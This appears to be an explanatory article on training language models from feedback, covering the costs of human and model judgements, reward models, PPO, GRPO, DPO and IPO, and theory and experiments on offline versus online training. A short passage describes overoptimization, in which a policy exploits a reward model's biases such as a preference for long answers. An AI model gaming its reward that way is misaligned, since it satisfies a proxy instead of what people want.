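# How the amount of feedback changes which training algorithms work best

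## Feedback, what it costs, and how it trains a model

In training from feedback, developers adjust a language model according to judgements of its answers. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue a text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model that had only been pretrained gave the name George W. Bush and continued with other officials, calendar entries and scraps of web pages. A model that had also been through the later training named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

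The judgements can come from paid people, other models, programs or users, and their prices can differ by a factor of ten thousand or more. A training method that suits a developer with a thousand judgements may waste money for a developer with ten million.

### The training loop

Training proceeds in a loop. It starts from a prompt, which is a question or request. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response by drawing one token at a time, each with a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the probability of the whole response as a product:

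$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the network that training changes. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt yields different responses. A person or a program judges each response, and an update shifts the weights slightly to make responses judged good more probable and those judged bad less probable. The process repeats with new prompts, often for thousands of rounds. Online training samples new responses from the policy as it changes. Offline training skips the sampling step and uses responses collected beforehand.

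People rarely judge responses during this loop. OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by collecting people's judgments before the loop began. By Lambert's account, the developers first trained a pretrained model to imitate about 10,000 example answers. They then collected people's rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts and used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Finally, they ran the loop on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring every response the policy generated.

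### Who judges, and at what price

In the classic form of feedback, the human comparison, a labeller reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The rating scale may have five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly keep only which response won. Comparisons are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. They only rank the two responses, so the better one may still be wrong.

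A judge model does the same job from written instructions. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while labels from models have low noise and high bias. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) supports at least the claim that model labels have low noise. The researchers had one judge model vote 32 times on each of about 216,000 pairs of responses, shuffling the order of the two. On average, 92% of the votes on a pair agreed with its majority for general helpfulness and 88% for summaries. Consistent votes can still be wrong, so the researchers also compared a second judge model with two human annotators. The annotators agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summaries, and the judge agreed with them on between 66% and 78%. The sample was only 50 comparisons per task and the annotators were two of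 the researchers, but their disagreement suggests that a single label can be unreliable.

For some tasks, a program called a verifier can judge the model's output. It might run a test suite on code or compare the final answer to a maths problem with a reference. The checks cost next to nothing, but tasks that a program can check are scarce. For *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) assembled maths problems for training and removed proofs, which an answer matcher cannot grade, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by picking an option without useful reasoning. About 261,000 problems remained.

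Users supply a fourth kind of feedback when they press a thumbs-up button or pick one of two answers. This feedback is a by-product of use, and it may measure something other than quality. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on comparisons inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, and the trained models performed worse than the untrained baseline in all three model families. They suspect that Reddit scores reflect humour and visibility as much as helpfulness, though forum comments are also poor examples of how an assistant should reply.

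Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. Banerjee and colleagues use a labour-only figure of $1.30, derived from a 2022 crowdwork bill. Simpler tasks cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), each human label on a TikTok comment for a hate speech study cost 8 cents. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers' interpretations of the word "they" cost 41 cents an example, or 93 cents after the researchers discarded workers whose answers were unusable.

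*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) puts the cost of a thousand judgements by a model at $0.10 to $2.00, using November 2026 list prices. The most expensive judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cost $12.18 per thousand. At $1.30, one human comparison costs as much as about a hundred judgements from Astra or thirteen thousand from the cheapest model. On hard comparisons, more expensive judges are more accurate. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that on JudgeBench, a test for judge models, a small model costing at most $0.29 per thousand judgements scored 69.9%, while GPT-5.6, reasoning before it answers, scored 93.4% at $6.76 per thousand. A model can also cost nearly as much as a person. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that a premium model using about 10,000 tokens per example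 would cost 36 cents per example, close to the 41 pence that its crowdworkers cost.

### Two counts that "plentiful feedback" confuses

A developer who claims to have plenty of feedback may mean either many labels or many queries. Labels are judgements from the source that the developer actually wants to satisfy, and M is the number of labels. Queries are calls to a stand-in for that source, such as a reward model or a judge model, and Q is the number of queries.

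An example budget shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a developer who wants to satisfy people buys 5,000 human comparisons at $1.30 each and uses them to train a reward model with 8 billion parameters, the size Lanchantin and colleagues used for open-ended requests. For models of that size, Banerjee and colleagues quote a hosted price, from July 2026, of 5 cents per million tokens read and 8 cents per million tokens written. Assume each prompt and each response is 500 tokens long. The policy, which also has 8 billion parameters, reads the prompt and writes the response. The reward model then reads both and writes nothing.

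| Item | Count | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons (M) | 5,000 | $1.30 | $6,500 |
| Sampled responses | 4,000,000 | $0.000065 | $260 |
| Reward-model scores (Q) | 4,000,000 | $0.00005 | $200 |

For less than $7,000, the developer gets M = 5,000 and Q = 4 million, enough to score four responses to each of a million prompts. Doubling Q would cost another $460, and doubling M another $6,500. One label costs about as much as sampling and scoring 11,000 responses. The total leaves out the computation for the updates, which is considerable. In most of their runs, for example, Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 processors for training and 8 for generating responses.

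Those four million scores contain no new information about what people want. They all come from one reward model that the developer fitted to 5,000 comparisons, and scoring the same response twice returns the same number. The reward model does generalize beyond those 5,000 pairs, because it is normally initialized from a language model that already represents a great deal about text. But if it has learned to favor long answers, that bias affects all four million scores, and a policy trained hard enough against them will exploit it, a problem known as overoptimization.

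M has to be counted carefully because comparisons can overlap. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Those pairs give much less information than 36 separate labels, because they all come from one labeller's reading of one prompt. When the developers shuffled the pairs into the data as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it memorised its examples and did worse on new ones. They therefore grouped all the pairs from one prompt into a single update.

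Banerjee and colleagues came close to comparing the two counts directly. For $1,000 they could get either 769 human comparisons or nearly 100,000 machine-made pairs, labelled with some three million votes from judge models and no human labels. At every budget up to $1,000, the machine-labelled data did as well as the human data or better. However, most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, and for one model the share of answers that beat a reference fell from 88% to 79% at the highest spending. The best human dataset kept improving, and at $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, it overtook the machine-labelled data on helpfulness for two of the three models. It never caught up on summaries. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of data also contained different prompts and responses, and a judge model decided which answers won. Still, we would expect early gains that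 level off when many queries go to a single imperfect stand-in for human judgment.

If the developer only wants a correct final answer, every check by a verifier is a label, so M equals Q. But if they also want sound reasoning, a verifier that just matches answers is a proxy, because it passes lucky guesses.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model has to turn "this one is better" into numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

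$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "wins against". Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small output layer that reads off one number at the end of the response. For each comparison, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, training lowers the loss

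$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected response one point higher, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is stronger. Developers commonly train on the data only once to avoid overfitting. The formula reduces all preferences to one scale, so it can't represent a labeller's reasons or disagreement between groups of people.

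### What the policy is supposed to become

Given a score for every response, the obvious aim would be to make the average score as high as possible. Developers add a brake, because the score is only an estimate and the starting model has abilities worth keeping. The brake is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, the model as it was before this stage:

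$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

In words: sample responses from the trained policy, ask how many times more probable each is than it used to be, and average the logarithms. The unit is the nat. A policy whose responses are all ten times as probable as they were under the reference has moved 2.3 nats, the natural logarithm of ten. The objective is then

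$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines of algebra:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, equally likely at the start, with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, their probabilities become 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%, a KL divergence of 0.71 nats from the reference policy. With $\beta = 3$, they become 44%, 23%, 16% and 16%, and the divergence is 0.10 nats.

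The reference policy still matters after the reweighting. A response that it would never produce keeps a probability of zero whatever its score, and a response a thousand times rarer than another must score $6.9\beta$ points higher to become equally likely.

Real prompts have too many possible responses to score them all or compute $Z(x)$, so training methods approximate this solution from a limited number of samples and scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for instance, rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

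### How a score becomes an update

The older route is the policy gradient. Sample a response, score it, and work out which small change in the weights would make that exact response more probable. Then take a step in that direction, longer for a higher score, and backwards if the score is negative:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes the response more probable, and the baseline $b(x)$ is an estimate of the score a typical response to the prompt would get. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage. Averaged over many samples, these steps raise the expected score, but each step is noisy because it uses only a few random responses. Subtracting the baseline removes much of this noise without changing the average direction. For example, when every response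 to an easy prompt scores well, the updates no longer push up the probability of all of them.

Algorithms differ largely in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the early standard for RLHF, trains an additional network to predict the score still to come at each token and uses that prediction as the baseline. It also updates the model several times on each batch of samples, and stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved a set fraction in the intended direction.

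Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, doesn't need the extra network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. If the four responses with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 form such a group, the average is 1 and the advantages are +2, 0, −1 and −1. The update makes the first response more probable and the last two less so, and it leaves the second alone even though its score was positive. DeepSeek's version also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here 1.22. Critics point out that this magnifies the updates from groups whose scores barely differ. However, omitting the division shrinks the update from a hard problem that only one or two samples solved. Lanchantin and colleagues omit it.

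PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the score, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Many developers who train with verifiers omit it.

Because each response's advantage is measured against the group average, every advantage is zero if all four responses get the same score. The update then does nothing, although the developer has paid for four samples and four scores. This happens often with a verifier that returns only right or wrong. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs on maths problems, roughly half the problems in each batch gave no training signal because the policy had solved them every time or not at all.

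Wasted samples cost more as responses get longer. At the hosted prices above, generating 500 tokens costs $0.00004, while a maths solution of 20,000 tokens costs $0.0016, forty times as much, and checking its last line costs almost nothing. Sampling therefore makes up nearly the whole cost of feedback for such a task, whereas labels make up nearly all of it for a chat assistant that has to please people. DPO in its basic form uses labels and makes no queries, while GRPO can make millions of queries to a reward model trained on a few thousand labels. The practical question is which method makes the best use of a given M, Q and sampling cost.

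## Training on a fixed set of comparisons

A developer with 5,000 stored comparisons can train a policy on them without sampling new responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this, DPO, which turns the KL-penalized objective into a loss on the stored pairs.

### From the objective to the loss

For one prompt, the objective is an average over the policy's responses. Each response contributes its score minus $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization, and the score can then move inside the logarithm. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the resulting form, here without the constant factor:

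$$\min_\pi\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(y \mid x) \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right) - \log Z(x)$$

The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore the reweighted reference policy $\pi^*$. Taking the logarithm of its formula and solving for the score gives

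$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the two $Z(x)$ terms cancel and nobody has to compute them. What remains is the probability of a human choice, expressed in terms of policies alone. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy being trained in the place of $\pi^*$ and look for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. With $h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for a response's log-ratio to the reference, the loss on one pair is

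$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_c) - h(y_r)]\big)$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\beta h$ as the score, so the policy is its own reward model. The quantity in the outer brackets is the margin. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and the reference are identical, and 0.05 once the margin reaches 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

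### A target for the margin

Most stored pairs carry a single label, which can lead DPO to overfit. Suppose 88% of people would prefer one response to another. If many of them label the pair, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 2, which corresponds to 88%. If only one person labels it, the data look unanimous, and the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. A separate reward model can overfit in the same way, but the policy then trains on its scores under an explicit KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that dropping the reward model removes a source of regularization, and that DPO can produce a policy that always gives the same response.

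Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). IPO replaces the score in the objective with the probability of beating a response from some fixed policy. A score can grow without limit, whereas a probability stops at one. The loss becomes a squared distance from a fixed target, with $\tau$ in the role of $\beta$:

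$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h(y_c) - h(y_r) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, IPO's target gap is 5, and the loss penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO could avoid it. The fixed target can also be too small. A gap of 5 means that the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one is 148 times what it was under the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair the wrong way round if the reference policy made the rejected response more than 148 times as probable as the chosen one.

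### Where the lost probability goes

Both losses depend only on the difference between two log-ratios. For example, if DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ has raised the chosen response's log-ratio to +2 and lowered the rejected one's to −3, the margin is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.47. The chosen response is then 7.4 times as probable as under the reference, and the rejected one is about one-twentieth as probable.

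If the log-ratios are instead −5 and −10, the margin is still 0.5 and the loss still 0.47, but the chosen response has become 148 times less probable and the rejected one 22,000 times less. IPO with $\tau = 0.1$ gives both outcomes a loss of zero. It limits the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, but each probability can still move far from the reference.

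Probabilities add up to one, so the probability the pair lost has gone to other responses. The DPO loss doesn't determine which ones. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that any policy that minimizes this loss still does so after we shrink the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by a common factor and spread the freed probability in any way over responses outside the data. In practice, the network's structure and the course of training determine where the probability goes.

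Training can lower the probability of the chosen response while raising that of a better one. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, where B's features lie halfway between those of A and C. Each response starts with a probability of 33%. Suppose the data compare only B with C, and B wins. The policy learns to favour whatever distinguishes B from C, and A has more of it. One possible result is 67% for A, 24% for B and 9% for C. B has lost probability despite being the chosen response, but if A is the best answer, the developer would want this result. If the responses shared no features, nothing in the data would favour A over a nonsensical response.

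Kim and colleagues observed both patterns in a language model. After one update on a single pair, the chosen response became more probable and the rejected one less probable, while the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed. When they trained on a full dataset, many chosen responses became less probable. They attribute this to responses overlapping in meaning, so that lowering the probability of one pair's rejected response can also lower the probability of another pair's chosen response.

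### Coverage

How much harm this freedom can do depends on coverage. Song and colleagues define it for stored responses that come from the reference policy. Global coverage holds with constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ if, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

"Every policy" includes, for each possible response, a policy that always gives it, so the reference policy must give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. Local coverage, their form of partial coverage, requires the same bound, with a constant $C_\kappa$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $\kappa$.

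Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while online training against a reward model needs only local coverage. Both use the same stored labels, so the online method's advantage comes entirely from fresh samples and queries.

Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, one of which, C, the reference policy never produces. Suppose it produces the other two, A and B, with probability 50% each, and that they are equally good, so the best policy is the reference policy itself. With $\beta = 0.1$, suppose also that DPO's implied scores for A and B are both 0.01 too low. Each response then has $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of its correct probability, and the missing 9.5% goes to C. Because the reference policy never produces C, the KL divergence from it is now infinite and the objective is minus infinity. The loss on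 the data stays close to its minimum, because no stored pair contains C.

Online training avoids this outcome because it measures the KL divergence on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference can raise the average score by at most $2R$. The penalty at the optimum can't exceed that gain, which limits the divergence to $2R/\beta$, or 20 nats for $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The rest of the proof bounds the learned scores' error on the trained policy's responses, given their known mean squared error of $\delta$ on the reference policy's responses. Switching distributions inflates the error by at most the coverage constant, so the shortfall from the best policy is of order $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\delta}$ for DPO and $C_\kappa\sqrt{\delta}$ for online training, with $\kappa = 2R/\beta$.

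These bounds explain the direction of the difference better than its size. A language model gives every response some probability, so global coverage always holds formally. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 500 tokens, there are $10^{2500}$ possible responses, and $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least that large. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can be exponentially large too. The counterexample shows that a disastrous policy is compatible with accurate scores on the data. But in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) question whether DPO training would ever arrive at that policy.

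The proof suggests a fix, which Song and colleagues call Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each training step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs. It also samples new responses from the current policy, uses them to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference, and adds the estimate to the loss as a penalty. Nobody scores the new responses, so HyPO needs no reward model and no additional feedback.

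Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 nats, compared with 69. On MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, DPO lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO barely changed it, at 8.09. PPO, which uses a reward model, still had a higher win rate than HyPO on the summaries. Controlling the divergence seems to recover part of the benefit of online training. Scoring the new responses also contributes to that benefit.

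### Few labels or many

Even with good coverage, DPO and reward-model training can make different use of the same M labels. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare them in a simplified setting where scores are linear in $d_R$ features and policies log-linear in $d_P$ features. Leaving out constants and a regularization term that appears in both bounds, the shortfall in true reward is

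$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{M}} \;\;\text{with a reward model}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta M} \;\;\text{with DPO}$$

Suppose both dimensions are 1,000 and $\beta$ is 0.1. With 5,000 labels, DPO's bound is 2.0 and the other is 0.45. True rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 2.0 guarantees nothing. The two bounds are equal at 100,000 labels, and with a million DPO's is lower, at 0.01 against 0.03. This crossover depends on holding $\beta$ fixed. If the developer tunes $\beta$ to the number of labels, DPO's bound becomes $\sqrt{d_P/M}$, and which bound is lower depends on which of the two models has fewer dimensions.

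Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that no linear score can represent. The reward model then has an error that more labels can't remove. DPO can shrink its corresponding error by lowering $\beta$ as labels accumulate, if the policy class contains the best policy.

That proviso matters, as Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show by working out all four combinations for unlimited labels:

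| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Reward-model training at least as good | Either can win |

Gopalan and colleagues give an example for the lower left cell. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single adjustable number. Raising it makes A more probable and B less probable. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so coverage is perfect. But nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and A usually wins, so DPO raises the number to fit them. With $\beta = 2$, the probability of B, the best response, falls to 19%, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.88. With unlimited labels, a separate reward model would learn all three rewards, and policy training would then lower the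 number. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, that adds auxiliary variables to the loss to account for the mismatch between the true rewards and those the policy can represent.

Both methods have some error when no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits people's preferences. For example, if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the scores imply that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 60%, no set of scores fits all three percentages, even though the ranking is consistent. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither a larger network nor more labels removes this error.

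It is less clear which cell of the table describes real models. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's task is harder than the reward model's, because a policy must choose each token given everything that might follow, while a reward model judges a finished response. They therefore expect a policy to reach its limits before a reward model of the same size does. But reward models are sometimes much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion.

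DPO's harder job also takes more labels. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $M$ labels, DPO's squared error in estimating the reward is at least of order $d/M$, while a reward model can reach $k \log d / M$. If 50 of 1,000 features are relevant, the reward model's error is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. Reaching the lower error requires an estimator that looks for sparse solutions, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't do, and the computationally efficient version has a weaker guarantee.

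In an experiment closer to practice, they compared a separately trained reward model with the scores implied by DPO, using a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and between 1,000 and 9,000 labels. The separate model outperformed DPO's scores as the number of labels fell. In both the theory and the experiment, a small M is not by itself a reason to prefer DPO.

### When stored comparisons are enough

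DPO is simpler to run and saves on sampling and scoring. Those savings matter little for a chat assistant like the one in the earlier budget, where labels made up most of the cost. They matter more when the labels already exist and the developer wants to train many times to compare settings or base models. Every run can use the same pairs, and the developer needs to compute each reference policy's probabilities only once. If the pairs came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference policy to imitate the chosen responses, so that it resembles the source of the data.

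The case for DPO is strongest when producing a sample takes more time or money than judging it. This is true of research agents, which answer a question by searching the web over many steps, because each attempt takes minutes and incurs search fees. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters entirely offline. The agent first imitated 33,000 successful searches by stronger models and then went through DPO on about 21,000 stored pairs. To make the pairs, the researchers had the imitation-trained agent attempt each question several times, scored the attempts with a judge model, paired the best two with the worst two, and dropped ties. These judgements are queries rather than labels, since a model made them. The attempts came from the reference policy, as the coverage theory assumes.

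The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on six tests, alongside the results for WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size that had online training.

| Test | OffSeeker, imitation only | OffSeeker, after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
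| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score by 1 to 4 points, and each agent leads on three tests. The two agents were trained on different data, so the table can't isolate the effect of online training. Other agents' results suggest that the effect varies widely. On BrowseComp-ZH, online training raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2's score from 28.3 to 44.1 but lowered the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive's from 15.7 to 15.1.

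Zhou and colleagues also measured what online training would have cost them. Fifty steps of GRPO took 20 to 30 minutes each and cost about $350 in total search fees. They estimate more than $2,900 for WebExplorer's full training. They report no search fees for their own training, but this excludes the cost of collecting the data. At their price of $1 per thousand searches and an average of 11 tool calls per question, the 33,000 imitation examples needed some 370,000 calls. If most of those calls were searches, collecting the examples cost about as much as the GRPO run, before counting discarded attempts and the stronger models' fees. Zhou and colleagues have released the data, however, so further training runs can reuse it without search fees.

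## Why sampling from the current model helps when no new labels are bought

A developer who has 5,000 labels can train on them directly with DPO or IPO, or fit a reward model to them and train the policy online against its scores. The second method usually produces a better policy, which is puzzling because the scores contain no new information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) bases this puzzle on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data cannot add information about their source.

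### Why the two routes should agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions the detour changes nothing. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the scoring functions that DPO can express through a policy. Both methods lower the same Bradley-Terry loss on the same labels, so they arrive at the same scores:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

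Putting these scores into the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives the policy that online training looks for:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x)$$

and $Z(x)$ is 1, because the DPO policy's probabilities already add up to one. If DPO has doubled a response's probability, the reward model scores that response at $0.69\beta$, and online training doubles its probability too.

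The proof holds for any number of labels and doesn't require coverage. It assumes that both kinds of training find the exact optimum, that this optimum is unique, and that the policy network can represent it. Song and colleagues' coverage theorem gives online training an advantage because it bounds the reward model's scores but not the scores implied by a DPO policy. Developers often build the reward model from the same network and starting weights as the policy, so the equivalence should hold at least roughly in practice.

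### How large the gap is

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches while holding nearly everything else equal. They used four public datasets of human comparisons, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and users' votes on chatbots. For each dataset, they trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters, which takes two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer. They then used the gold models in place of people to relabel every stored pair.

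In the offline arm, a 770-million-parameter policy trained on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. In the online arm, the researchers first fitted a preference model of the same size to those pairs. The policy then trained with the same loss on pairs of its own samples, which the small preference model labelled. Each online run took 4,000 steps with 32 pairs per step, so it used 128,000 fresh pairs and no additional gold labels.

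The researchers compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, a policy trained online against the gold model, and used the gold model to pick the winners. They plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the reference policy so that they could compare policies that had used the same optimization budget. With both online and offline training, the win rate rose and later fell, which is overoptimization. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same divergence. Its lead was clear for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Tuning can't explain the lead, because the researchers tried several learning rates, IPO targets and training lengths offline but only one setting online.

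The gap is smaller on ordinary benchmarks. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO, using at most 60,908 comparisons from each of five datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same comparisons as DPO and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks, and the last three columns give PPO's lead over DPO in points.

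| Source of comparisons | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

PPO scores higher than DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average, while changing the dataset moves DPO's average by as much as 6.3 points. Across the five datasets, PPO leads by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and trails by 2.5 in truthfulness. The coding lead is more consistent across datasets than the safety lead, almost all of which comes from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on their votes lowered the model's safety score from 91.8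 to 67.3 with DPO, but only to 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues also found that the PPO models were far more likely to work through a maths problem step by step without examples of this in the prompt, which may account for the gain in reasoning.

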